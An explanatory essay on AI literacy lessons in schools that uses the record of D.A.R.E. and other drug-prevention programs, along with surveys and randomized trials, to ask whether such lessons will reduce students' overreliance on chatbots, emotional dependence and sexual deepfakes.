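# What failed drug education programs predict about AI literacy curricula

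## AI literacy lessons and why they are compared with drug education

AI literacy lessons teach students how AI systems work and fail, and how to use them, check them and sometimes decline to use them. Schools hope the lessons will reduce overreliance on chatbots and harmful use. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or handing a chatbot work that the student needed to do personally. Harmful use includes emotional dependence on a chatbot and making fake sexual images of classmates.

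In the 1980s and 1990s, most American school systems adopted a drug-prevention program before anyone had shown that it worked. When researchers later tested it, they found no effect on drug use. Supporters of AI literacy lessons now cite that episode as a reason to teach them, but it is also a good reason to doubt that the lessons will work.

### What the lessons contain

*The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, found no single definition of AI literacy and no single view of how to teach it. The closest thing to a standard is a framework for primary and secondary schools, presented on 18 June 2026 by the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that also runs international school tests. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes AI literacy as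 a combination of technical knowledge, skills and attitudes, with 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Common Sense, an American nonprofit that publishes lessons for schools, stresses that AI literacy is about understanding the technology and its effects, not learning to operate ChatGPT or Claude.

The OECD and European Union's framework document, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), pairs each competence with classroom activities. To learn how models work, students decide which common phrases, such as "AI understands", are misleading and write better descriptions. To learn about errors, small groups check whether AI-generated restaurant tips for their own town are out of date or invented. In a prompting lesson, students compare the feedback that two versions of a prompt produced on the same idea and explain what made one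 version better. Ethics lessons cover face recognition that performs differently across groups of people and AI-generated music that imitates a famous artist. To practice deciding whether to use AI at all, students walk to corners of the room with labels such as "AI Only" and "Human Only" as the teacher calls out everyday tasks. They defend their choice to classmates who chose differently, and may switch corners. Rowe (2026), in a post of the same title announcing the framework, says that refusing or limiting AI can be a responsible choice.

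Similar lessons are already under way. In Charleston, South Carolina, Gecker and Bynum describe a student course in which a chatbot helping with a research paper presents nonexistent studies as real. Another part of the course warns students against typing personal information into AI tools. At a training day for the district's teachers, the instructor asked an AI tool for a world map, and it labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". The instructor recommended the demonstration for any class that trusts these tools too much. In Passaic, New Jersey, according to Education Week's *‘It’s Not Magic’* (2025), a teacher had Google's Gemini write a story from the pupils' suggestions, and the class then discussed whether it would be right for the teacher to sell a story written that way. In the New York Times' *A.I. Literacy Is the New Drivers Ed at This Newark School* (2026), a teacher at a Newark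 high school compared its AI course to preparing for a driver's license exam.

Most of these examples concern overreliance. Some collections have separate lessons on harmful use. Common Sense offers "AI Chatbots & Friendship", "Deepfakes & Consent" and "Drifting Toward the Chatbot" for grades 6 to 12. Many of its lessons last 15 to 20 minutes.

### How fast schools are adopting them

Students began using AI before they were taught about it. According to Common Sense's 2026 research, 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI, 24% of them every day, and 70% of teenagers use it for schoolwork. Among the children who use AI, 57% have asked it about their health or body, and 42% of daily users say that going a month without it would be somewhat or very hard. European figures vary with the survey. The Commission says that 68% of teenagers use AI. The German edition of the framework,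 *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), cites a 2025 survey by Google and Livity in which 88% of those aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week.

Teaching about AI lags behind its use. Only 51% of the children in Common Sense's research had heard from a school or teacher how to tell whether information from AI is accurate, and 43% of teenagers did not know their school's rules on AI, did not understand them or were unsure.

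There is no good count of how many American schools teach AI literacy. Education Week (2025) called the number unclear and pointed to a few early districts, including Passaic, which teaches it from kindergarten to sixth grade, and Washington County, Maryland, which teaches it in middle and high school. Gecker and Bynum report that 37 states had published official guidance on AI by August 2026. Utah law requires every district to have an AI policy by July 2027, and over the past year the state's AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's teachers. These numbers measure official attention, and a district can have a policy and teachers with a day's training but still teach its students nothing about AI.

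National governments are also promoting AI literacy. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up AI education in schools and make students "AI-literate", though a Daily Caller News Foundation commentary complained that school boards had no clear federal guidelines for buying AI products. The European framework is voluntary, but *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU announced on 19 November 2026 that education ministers had called for AI skills at every level of education. China's Ministry of Education issued its own framework on 30 November. It has 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking, and sets separate requirements for primary, junior high and senior high school. *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (Global Times, 2026) reports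 that local authorities must include AI literacy in their evaluations of students and of educational quality.

Testing may be a stronger push than any of these documents. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include Media and AI Literacy in 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the assessment plan, describes tasks in which students use a simulated browser and chat tool, for example to analyse a news page. The results will let governments compare their students with those of other countries, which gives governments a reason to start teaching the subject before 2029. The results will not show which lessons work, because PISA does not assign a curriculum to some schools and withhold it from others. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues write that it is essential to continuously monitor how well such teaching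 works in the real world.

So far there is little evidence on whether AI literacy programs work. The European think tank interface looked at AI training for workers, which Article 4 of the EU's AI Act calls for, and found no published evidence that any public or private program achieves what the article requires. Schools are a different setting, and a few trials with students exist. Still, frameworks and mandates have come first and trials later, which is the order that worries people who know the history of drug education.

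### D.A.R.E. and the warning about internet safety

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., put police officers in classrooms to warn children about drugs. Millions of children completed the original program between 1983 and 2009, and Scientific American's *The New D.A.R.E. Program* calls it the most popular substance-abuse prevention program in the United States. As many as 80% of the country's school systems adopted it. Part of its appeal was that the officers were respected adults whom parents and principals were glad to see in school. Rigorous evaluations came only after D.A.R.E. had become the standard choice, and they found it ineffective. Certified officers still teach D.A.R.E. lessons, but with a different core curriculum.

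The adoption figure comes from Lisa Jones and David Finkelhor, who study crimes against children at the University of New Hampshire. Around 2011, they warned in *Increasing Youth Safety and Responsible Behavior Online* that schools were about to repeat drug education's mistake with internet safety. Hundreds of programs were on the market, with engaging games and catchy phrases, but there was no evidence that any of them worked. As in drug education, they saw public alarm about a new danger lead to a rush of products and then to wide adoption based on how the material felt. They added that an ineffective program is very hard to replace once it is everywhere.

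Much of their paper explains why people misjudge programs they have seen. Students may rate a session highly because it was a change from ordinary class. The parents and children who respond best may be the ones who never needed the program. A story about one child who did the right thing afterwards is little evidence about the rest, and developers and funders have a stake in believing that their work succeeds. An untested lesson may also do harm. Some warnings about drugs, cigarettes and alcohol had a boomerang effect, making these substances more attractive to young people. Jones and Finkelhor suggest this may happen because some teenagers resent instruction and do the opposite, and others had not thought of the behavior until an adult brought it up.

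They were just as critical of the reasoning behind the lessons. "Think before you post" assumes that young people harass each other online because they are impulsive, which nobody had shown. "Don't give out personal information" is a rule that no internet user can always follow, and many teenagers had broken it without anything bad happening to them. Some AI lessons give similar advice. Charleston's course tells students always to verify factual information from generative AI, "especially for your classwork". A student who uses a chatbot twenty times a day will not check every answer, and will often find that the unchecked answers were right.

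Jones and Finkelhor took seriously the objection that children are being hurt now and schools cannot wait, but answered that even a ten-minute video may be worse than nothing if it wastes class time and leaves the community believing it has dealt with the problem. The Federal Communications Commission was about to make teaching about online behavior a condition of a school funding program, and they asked it to delay or phase in the rule and to help fund evaluations. In the meantime, they said, schools should prefer programs that use methods with a record of success in other fields, draw on what researchers know about the problem, avoid methods already shown to fail, and are trying to evaluate their own results. A district that must choose an AI literacy curriculum in 2026 is in much the same position and could use the same criteria.

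### The argument that drug education supports AI lessons

David Nurenberg (2026), in *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs*, instead concludes from the same history that schools must teach AI literacy. Nurenberg teaches high school English and dislikes AI, which he says erodes students' thinking every day. He writes that teachers implore students to stay away from it, although everyone knows that "just say no", the anti-drug slogan of the 1980s, failed with drugs and with teenage sex. He also argues that policing AI use is impossible and that no take-home assignment is fully "AI-proof".

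In Nurenberg's own lessons, students search a chatbot's summary of a novel for omissions and mistakes, and write arguments against its interpretation using evidence from the text. They compare their own notes with those of an AI note-taker, and ask the same political question in two wordings to see how the answers change. He reports that students lose their awe of AI and start to doubt that it saves time, given how much checking it needs.

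Mike Kentz, who teaches college writing and runs a company that sells AI simulations to educators, argues in an essay for The Hechinger Report that AI is a drug, and that "Just Say No" does not work but "Drug literacy works". He had students interrogate chatbots that play fictional characters, and when he offered them another round months later, the idea bored them. He compares this kind of controlled exposure to a vaccine.

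The failure of the slogan "Just say no" is a reason to expect little from telling students to avoid AI. But D.A.R.E. was a program of lessons, and its failure shows that schools can teach a subject for years without changing what students do. Nurenberg and Kentz's argument therefore also depends on the claim that their kind of lesson belongs with the drug education that worked, which may be true. According to Jones and Finkelhor, the more effective programs of the next generation taught resistance skills and tried to change peer-group norms, and prevention research in general favors active practice over lectures. Nurenberg's classes include a good deal of practice, but Kentz's explanation, that people who know more about a drug develop better judgment about it, is closer to the older idea that information protects people.

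Neither essay includes a test of the lessons it describes. Both teachers report what they saw in their own students, which is the kind of evidence that misled the supporters of D.A.R.E. The students may well have changed, but they may also have learned what their teacher hoped to hear, or grown bored with chatbots for other reasons. Nurenberg worries that even successful lessons could lead students from skepticism into cynicism, where they decide that the truth can't be known.

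### How trials measure whether a lesson works

Suppose a school runs an optional AI lesson, and a month later the students who attended are copying fewer chatbot answers than those who didn't. The lesson may have had no effect, because careful students may have been more likely to attend. A randomized trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the lesson. If a researcher randomly splits 200 students, 60 of whom habitually copy, into two groups of 100, each group will get roughly 30 of the copiers and roughly half of every other kind of student, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ, the cause is either the lesson or chance, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance would plausibly produce. Because classmates talk to each other, school researchers often use cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign whole classes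 or schools instead of individual students.

For results on a scale, such as test scores, researchers report an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores. If the lesson group averages 72 points, the comparison group averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* = (72 − 70) / 10 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average student who took the lesson did better than about 58% of those who did not. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

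The risk ratio is the usual measure for things that a student either does or does not do. It is the share of the lesson group that does them divided by the share of the comparison group that does. If 18 of 100 students in the lesson group hand in an essay that a chatbot wrote, against 24 of 100 in the comparison group, the risk ratio is 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that the lesson group did worse, as in a boomerang effect. The ratio does not show how common the behavior is. If the counts were 3 and 4 students, it would still be 0.75, but the difference would be one student in a hundred instead of six. Estimating the ratio precisely also requires a large trial. With only 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.44 to 1.29, so the lesson might have cut the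 behavior by half or made it somewhat more common.

A lesson can also improve one of knowledge, attitudes or behavior without improving the others. A student who can explain that chatbots invent sources has gained knowledge, and one who now thinks it important to check sources has changed an attitude, but behavior changes only when the student opens the source with an essay due. Jones and Finkelhor caution that correct answers on a questionnaire after a program do not show that it worked, since the answers may be easy to guess or already known, and students who know the right answer may still act differently at their computers. The evaluations they trust most have a comparison group, random assignment, checks that teachers delivered the program as designed, a later follow-up, and a measure of behavior as well as of knowledge and attitudes.

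Even behavior may be the wrong target if it is only a stand-in for the harm. Jones and Finkelhor point out that talking to strangers online is not itself an injury, though some people think it leads to one. Checking a chatbot's answers is also only a stand-in, because a student could check every answer and still accept the wrong ones.

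## Choosing which behavior a lesson should change

The goal of getting students to "use AI responsibly" doesn't specify a behavior that a lesson could change or a trial could measure. It covers overreliance, such as accepting AI's wrong answers or having it do schoolwork, and harmful use, such as depending emotionally on chatbots or making fake sexual images of classmates. These four behaviors have different causes, so a lesson that reduces one may not affect the others.

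### Accepting wrong answers

Students can trust a chatbot too much or too little. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) contrasts underreliance, which means rejecting correct output, with accepting flawed output without checking it. A student who distrusts everything will never fall for an invented source, but will also miss a lot of useful help.

Both errors appear in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT on quiz problems. In 13 conversations, about 4%, the student followed incorrect, irrelevant advice and got the problem wrong. In 46, the student followed correct but irrelevant advice and got it wrong. In another 46, the student ignored correct advice and got it wrong. The paper concludes that these students did not over-rely on AI, but the count of 13 depends on how often ChatGPT gave bad advice. Students ignored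 incorrect, irrelevant advice and reached the right answer in only 9 conversations, so they avoided being misled by it no more than half the time.

The most common outcome, seen in 66 conversations, was that the student followed correct guidance and still got the problem wrong. Those students needed to know more about the subject, which a lesson about AI would not have taught them.

Many students also lack basic knowledge about chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones, and 42% thought it could. Children who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works did hardly better, at 37%. The question is blunt, because current chatbots often correct false statements, and children who said AI could tell the difference may have had that in mind.

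The other likely cause is the wish to save effort. A student may know that chatbots make mistakes and be able to find them, but decide that looking is not worth the time.

### Handing over schoolwork

Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2026. Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 63% get answers from it in at least one way: 35% improve the answer using what they know, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 25% use it unchanged. Since 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, about one teenager in six hands in unaltered answers at least some of the time. A larger share of these users, 77%, get help without direct answers, such as feedback on something they have already written.

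According to K-12 Dive, the research organization RAND found that the share of American high school students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% during 2025. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports that 75% of young AI users in Germany had used it for homework or learning. Neither figure shows how much of this use was copying and how much was studying.

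More AI use does not have to mean more cheating, either. Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 4,354 students at six American high schools, taken about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The survey found that AI had not changed the patterns of cheating there. Students who would once have copied from a friend may have switched to a chatbot. However, the data are now more than two years old and rely on what students admitted.

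Students who struggle use AI for schoolwork somewhat more often. In the survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 56% of those who have a hard time focusing on assignments use it at least weekly, compared with 45% of other students, and the gap is similar for those who find math hard. Among children who use AI for homework every day, 28% find homework hard to start or finish without it. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university and found that their beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how much they relied on it for writing, while their AI skills predicted the way they relied on it, such as whether they questioned its output or let it think for them. Only 4.5% fell into the "Dependent" group. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they do not show that teaching AI skills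 would change students' habits.

### What ten minutes of AI help did to unaided work

A student who hands work over to AI can get every answer right and still become less persistent and do worse when working alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured these effects in three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in studies. One group worked through a series of problems with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a comparison group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone attempted the same three problems alone. The whole session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

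Two of the experiments used fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice material. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip problems. Liu and colleagues used skipping as their measure of giving up.

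| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved without AI: AI group vs. comparison | Skipped: AI group vs. comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 307 | 57% vs. 73% (*d* = −0.42) | 20% vs. 11% (*d* = 0.25) |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% vs. 77% (*d* = −0.19) | 10% vs. 7% (*d* = 0.10, not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% vs. 89% (*d* = −0.42) | 8% vs. 1% (*d* = 0.42) |

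The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak performers in the AI group.

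The improved version decided whom to exclude using three easy problems that everyone did before the practice began. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the chatbot, so that both groups lost something. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, and chance could easily explain the gap in skipping. The reading experiment had similar safeguards and found larger effects on both measures, but with far fewer people.

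In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for people who said they had not used the chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these scores don't show that hints are harmless or that answers are harmful. Those who said they didn't use it also did better than the comparison group, who had no chatbot and solved 77%. Since neither group reported using AI, at least part of the pattern must come from differences between the people who chose to use the chatbot and those who didn't.

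The evidence that AI help lowers unaided performance is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes people give up is more mixed. Some of the drop in performance may come from missed practice, because the comparison group had just worked through up to 12 problems unaided. Missed practice would still be a problem for a teacher. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts into the next day, or whether it grows or fades with daily use. Adults earning about three dollars for a task with nothing at stake may also give up more easily than students with an exam coming.

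The chatbot's answers to the fraction problems were correct, so teaching these participants to spot AI errors would not have helped them.

### Depending emotionally on chatbots

In Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 37% of the AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, and 40% had used it to practice conversations or social skills. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a newer figure of four in five teenagers, but that figure combines two very different uses, schoolwork and emotional support.

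Talking to a chatbot about a bad day is not dependence. Only 5% of the children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before any person, and 11% of the AI users sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do. Common Sense Media also reports that 29% of users show at least one of three signs of dependency. One sign is trouble doing homework without AI. Another is that a month without AI would be hard, though many people might say the same of other useful tools, such as a calculator or a bus pass. The 11% figure is probably the best available guide to how many young users might be at risk, but it is far from enough to diagnose dependence.

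Loneliness is the most plausible cause. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. Among AI users who find it hard to make friends, 22% feel that AI understands them better than most people do, compared with 8% of those who make friends easily. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot show whether loneliness leads to AI use, AI use leads to loneliness, or something else leads to both. If loneliness comes first, a lesson explaining that a chatbot has no feelings may be accurate but irrelevant, because the student may already know that and have nobody else to talk to.

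### Using AI against classmates

Sexual fake images are the hardest of the four behaviors to count. Common Sense Media found that 75% of young AI users had used it to create things such as images, videos, stories or music, but that category does not separate sexual fakes from harmless creations. School records will miss cases too. Only a third of children who had been shown something by a chatbot that they felt was not OK told a trusted adult, and victims of sexual fakes may be even more reluctant.

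The motives are also guesswork. Common Sense describes experimentation and risk taking, and suggests that learning about the serious consequences "might prevent" it, but cites no test. Peer approval is another likely motive, because a student who makes such an image to amuse or impress friends needs them to see it. Ignorance of AI's flaws can hardly be the reason, because the student wants a convincing fake and the tool produces one.

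### How well the drug comparison fits

Drugs are rewarding immediately, but much of their harm comes later. Having AI do schoolwork follows the same pattern, since the student gains a free evening and discovers the missing knowledge in an exam weeks later. Emotional dependence on AI may follow it too, if comfort now leads to fewer friendships later, although nobody has established that it does. Accepting AI's wrong answers fits the pattern less well, because the student gains only the effort saved by not checking. Making a sexual deepfake brings an immediate reward, but most of the harm falls on someone else, which makes it more like bullying than smoking.

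Peer norms matter for AI as they do for drugs. One child told Common Sense Media that AI is in use "multiple times at school by everyone", but 24% of children in that survey used AI daily. Drug educators usually respond to such beliefs with norms education, which corrects students' overestimates of how many of their peers do something. This could backfire with homework, because a teacher who reported that 63% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork get answers from it might make copying look more normal. The teacher could not cite majority disapproval either. *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a summary of the RAND survey by California's school boards association (CSBA), reports that only 45% of students considered getting direct answers to homework to be cheating. Norms education seems better suited to sexual fakes, if a school can show that few students make them and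 most find them disgusting.

Adult warnings about AI can also contradict students' own experience. "Old people keep saying it is scary but I love it," one child wrote in the survey. Two thirds of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork say it helps them understand the work, not just finish it faster. They may be wrong about how much they learn, but a teacher who tells them AI is useless will not convince them.

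Drug programs and AI lessons differ in what counts as success. For a drug program aimed at children, less use is nearly always better. An AI lesson aims at selective use, and a student who stopped using AI might lose feedback, explanations or help with a disability. Many schools permit AI for some work, and the new frameworks include learning to create with it. An evaluator who counted every drop in AI use as a success would reward underreliance, such as ignoring good advice. Students in the quiz study did that more often than they followed advice that was both incorrect and irrelevant. Total avoidance, the goal of the drug model, does suit sexual fakes, because no amount of them is acceptable.

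Refusing a cigarette and rejecting a wrong AI answer also require different skills. Refusing a cigarette can take nerve, but students can easily recognize one. A student must notice that an answer about photosynthesis is wrong before rejecting it, and that may require the knowledge the homework was supposed to teach.

### The case for media literacy as the better comparison

Media-literacy lessons teach students to judge news, advertising and online claims. Judging a doubtful chatbot answer is much the same task as judging a doubtful headline. The aim in both cases is discernment, the ability to tell good claims from bad ones. General caution is a poor substitute because it leads students to reject more good claims as well as more bad ones.

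The stronger argument is that drug lessons have to work against a desire, since teenagers who drink usually want the alcohol. Hardly any student wants a wrong answer, so a lesson on checking AI can help students get something they already want. Half of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey put fact checking and critical thinking among the three skills that will matter most in their adult lives. If teenagers are willing to check AI's answers and nobody has shown them how, instruction could work even though it failed with drugs, and D.A.R.E.'s record would be a poor guide.

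For the problem of students accepting wrong answers, media literacy is a closer match than drug education, but the match is imperfect. A reader can look up who published a headline and what others say about that publisher, while a chatbot may give no source and can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Most of its answers to ordinary homework questions are also correct, so students get little practice at finding the bad ones and little reward for trying.

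### The case that students will take the shortcut anyway

Many students use AI for homework even though they believe it harms critical thinking. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports RAND's survey of students from middle school through college. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the results, notes that by December 2025, 62% used AI for homework help and 67% agreed that using it for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Both figures had risen during the year. At least 29% of all students (62 + 67 − 100) therefore held this belief and used AI for homework anyway. Schwartz told Education Week that thinking AI harms your critical thinking does not prove that it does. But even if these students are wrong, their behavior helps predict what a lesson will do, because it shows that believing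 AI is harmful has not stopped them from using it.

Students who don't check a chatbot's answers may be responding sensibly to the time and effort checking takes. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* draws on earlier work proposing that people unconsciously weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Suppose a chatbot gets one homework question in 20 wrong and each answer takes three minutes to check. A student who checks everything spends an hour to catch one mistake. If the chatbot improves to one error in 100, catching a mistake takes five hours. A lesson that shows students a few absurd errors may make them more suspicious for a while, but using a mostly reliable tool will wear that suspicion down. When a student has a chatbot write an essay to save an evening, the chatbot's flaws hardly matter, since the essay only has to be good enough.

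Surveys of general beliefs are weak evidence against good teaching, though. Agreeing that AI harms critical thinking is easy, and it doesn't give a student a plan for late at night with an essay due. Hossain's correlations also offer some hope. If they reflect cause and effect, a lesson could lead students to question AI's output or ask it for feedback, even if they used it just as much.

The argument for media literacy is strongest when the behavior is accepting wrong AI answers on work that students care about getting right. The argument from saved effort is strongest when the behavior is handing schoolwork over to AI. A curriculum that covers both behaviors should have a separate goal for each, and a school should not assume that students who catch more errors are also doing more of their own work. The table gives the most likely cause of each behavior and the trials that best predict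 whether a lesson could change it.

| Behavior | Likely cause | How firm the evidence on cause is | Most relevant trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers | Missing checking skill and subject knowledge, plus the effort of checking | Moderate: one field study and surveys of what students know | Media-literacy trials that measure discernment, and trials of AI literacy lessons |
| Handing over schoolwork | Saved effort, especially when the work is hard, and peers who do the same | Moderate for effort, weak for peers | Drug-prevention trials that taught skills or corrected norms, and experiments with tutoring tools that withhold answers |
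| Depending emotionally on chatbots | Loneliness and difficulty making friends | Weak: correlations that could run either way | Drug-prevention trials that taught social and coping skills, though none is a close match |
| Making sexual fakes of classmates | Peer approval, curiosity and risk taking | Very weak: mostly plausible guesses | Trials of online-safety and bullying-prevention programs |

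## Drug education that had no effect or did harm

The original D.A.R.E. curriculum consisted of 17 lessons taught by police officers in the last grades of elementary school, usually one a week for 45 to 60 minutes. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994), the lessons concentrated on recognizing and resisting social pressure to use drugs. They also covered facts about drugs, decision-making, self-esteem and healthy alternatives. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) notes that classroom teachers rated the role-playing exercises highly. Many AI literacy lessons similarly combine facts, decisions and practice, so D.A.R.E.'s record is relevant to them.

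### How little D.A.R.E. changed drug use

Three reviews combined the results of D.A.R.E. evaluations and found average effects on drug use far below a small *d* of 0.2. Ennett and colleagues searched for every evaluation from the program's first ten years, published or not, and kept the eight that met their standards. Short-term effects on drug use averaged 0.06 and ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. West and O'Neal (2004), in *Project D.A.R.E. Outcome Effectiveness Revisited*, combined 11 studies and found an average effect of 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08. Pan and Bai found 20 studies, and the 18 that measured drug use had an average effect of 0.05.

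Suppose 30 of every 100 students would use a drug without D.A.R.E. If the inclination to use drugs follows a bell curve and the program shifts that curve down by 0.06 standard deviations, 28 of every 100 would use it after taking the program.

| Review | Studies measuring drug use | Average *d* | Users per 100 students, if 30 would use without D.A.R.E. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ennett and colleagues | 8 | 0.06 | 28.0 |
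| Pan and Bai | 18 | 0.05 | 28.3 |
| West and O'Neal | 11 | 0.023 | 29.2 |

West and O'Neal's confidence interval runs from about 27 to about 31 users, so it includes both a slight decrease and a slight increase in drug use. No teacher or police officer could notice a change of one or two students in a hundred, which helps explain why so many of them sincerely believed the program worked.

Pan and Bai's average of 0.05 is probably too high, because it counts every study equally and the most favorable result, 0.36, came from a study with only 28 students in its comparison group. Weighting each study by its number of students lowers the average to about 0.03. D.A.R.E. did somewhat better on attitudes, self-esteem and social skills, with an average of 0.10, but these effects were smaller in studies that followed students for longer or used more rigorous statistics. A program's most favorable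 results are therefore likely to come from a questionnaire given in the last lesson.

### What was left after six and ten years

Two long studies found no delayed benefit from D.A.R.E. Shorter studies could have missed one because few sixth graders use drugs, so there was little drug use to prevent while those studies ran.

*Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education* (Rosenbaum and Hanson, 1998) followed 1,798 urban, suburban and rural students in a randomized experiment and surveyed them every year from sixth to twelfth grade. D.A.R.E. had no lasting effect on a wide range of drug-use measures, and the early gains had disappeared by the end. Urban and rural students showed some benefits, but suburban students who had taken D.A.R.E. used slightly more drugs than those who had not. This difference deserves only modest weight because differences between subgroups often turn out to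 be due to chance.

The same students also received varying amounts of other drug education in later grades, and those who received more of it used more drugs. This comparison was not randomized, so the extra lessons may have done harm, or schools may have added lessons because their students were already using drugs. Comparing schools by how much AI literacy they teach has the same problem, since a school that has just had a cheating scandal is likely to teach more of it.

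*Project DARE* (Lynam, Milich and colleagues, 1999), the ten-year study, surveyed 1,002 people at age 20 who had taken either D.A.R.E. or their school's standard drug education in sixth grade. The D.A.R.E. group did no better on any outcome. Because the comparison group also had drug lessons, the result shows that D.A.R.E. was no better than the standard lessons, which might themselves have been slightly useful or slightly harmful. *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education* (Clayton and colleagues, 1996), an earlier five-year study, found that D.A.R.E. affected attitudes, social skills and knowledge more than drug use, and that the effects tended to fade.

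Lynam and colleagues also suggested reasons the program stayed so popular. One, as summarized in the American Psychological Association's *Project D.A.R.E* (1999), is that most children who take D.A.R.E. don't go on to use drugs, and adults credit the program without realizing that most other children don't either. Lessons about sexual fakes will look successful for the same reason. If only two students in a school of a thousand would have made such an image, the other 998 would have behaved well without an assembly on the subject, so their good behavior afterward isn't evidence that it worked.

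### The redesigned program that increased drinking and smoking

D.A.R.E. responded to its critics by changing the curriculum. In 2001, Education Week reported that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, would put $13.7 million into a new version and pay for a five-year study of it. The new version, Take Charge of Your Life, had ten lessons in seventh grade and seven more in ninth.

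On paper, the new curriculum corrected most of what researchers had disliked about the old one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programs, describes lessons in communication, assertiveness and ways to refuse drugs. The lessons used large and small group discussions, realistic role-play, and increasingly complex scenarios in which students practiced the same skills. They also included norms education, which used national data to counter the belief that "everybody does it". D.A.R.E. officers still ran the lessons, but they led discussions instead of lecturing.

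The trial was far larger than any earlier test of D.A.R.E. Researchers randomly assigned 83 clusters of schools in six metropolitan areas, 41 to the program and 42 to a comparison group (Sloboda, Stephens and colleagues, 2009, *The Adolescent Substance Abuse Prevention Study*). Each cluster was a high school and the middle schools that feed it, so that students would stay in the same group when they changed schools. The researchers enrolled 19,529 seventh graders and surveyed them repeatedly until eleventh grade.

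In the first results, reported by Bowman (2002) in *Researchers See Promising Signs In DARE's New Drug Ed. Program*, students in the program scored 6% higher on decision-making, 5% higher on refusing drugs, and 4% lower on intending to use inhalants. Dennis Rosenbaum, one of the two researchers behind the six-year study, called the results "very mixed", and another expert said the real test would come as the students got older. The president of D.A.R.E. America nevertheless took the results as evidence that the program was ready to launch nationwide. A regional director said, "We don't believe we can wait the full five years", and expected to correct the program later if the research required it.

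By eleventh grade, significantly more students in the program than in the comparison group had drunk alcohol or smoked cigarettes in the past month. Students in the program also reported more binge drinking and drunkenness, but marijuana use did not differ overall. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals*, a summary of the trial, reports increases of 3.8% for alcohol and 4.1% for cigarettes. These are probably percentage points, which would mean about four more drinkers and four more smokers in every hundred students. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Taking Charge of Your Life* gives the same figures but only for students who had not been users at the start, so the overall increase may have been smaller.

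The harm appeared in past-month use, but the groups did not differ in past-year use. Everyone who drank in the past month also drank in the past year, so the program may have led occasional drinkers to drink more often without creating many new drinkers. The past-month result may also be partly due to chance.

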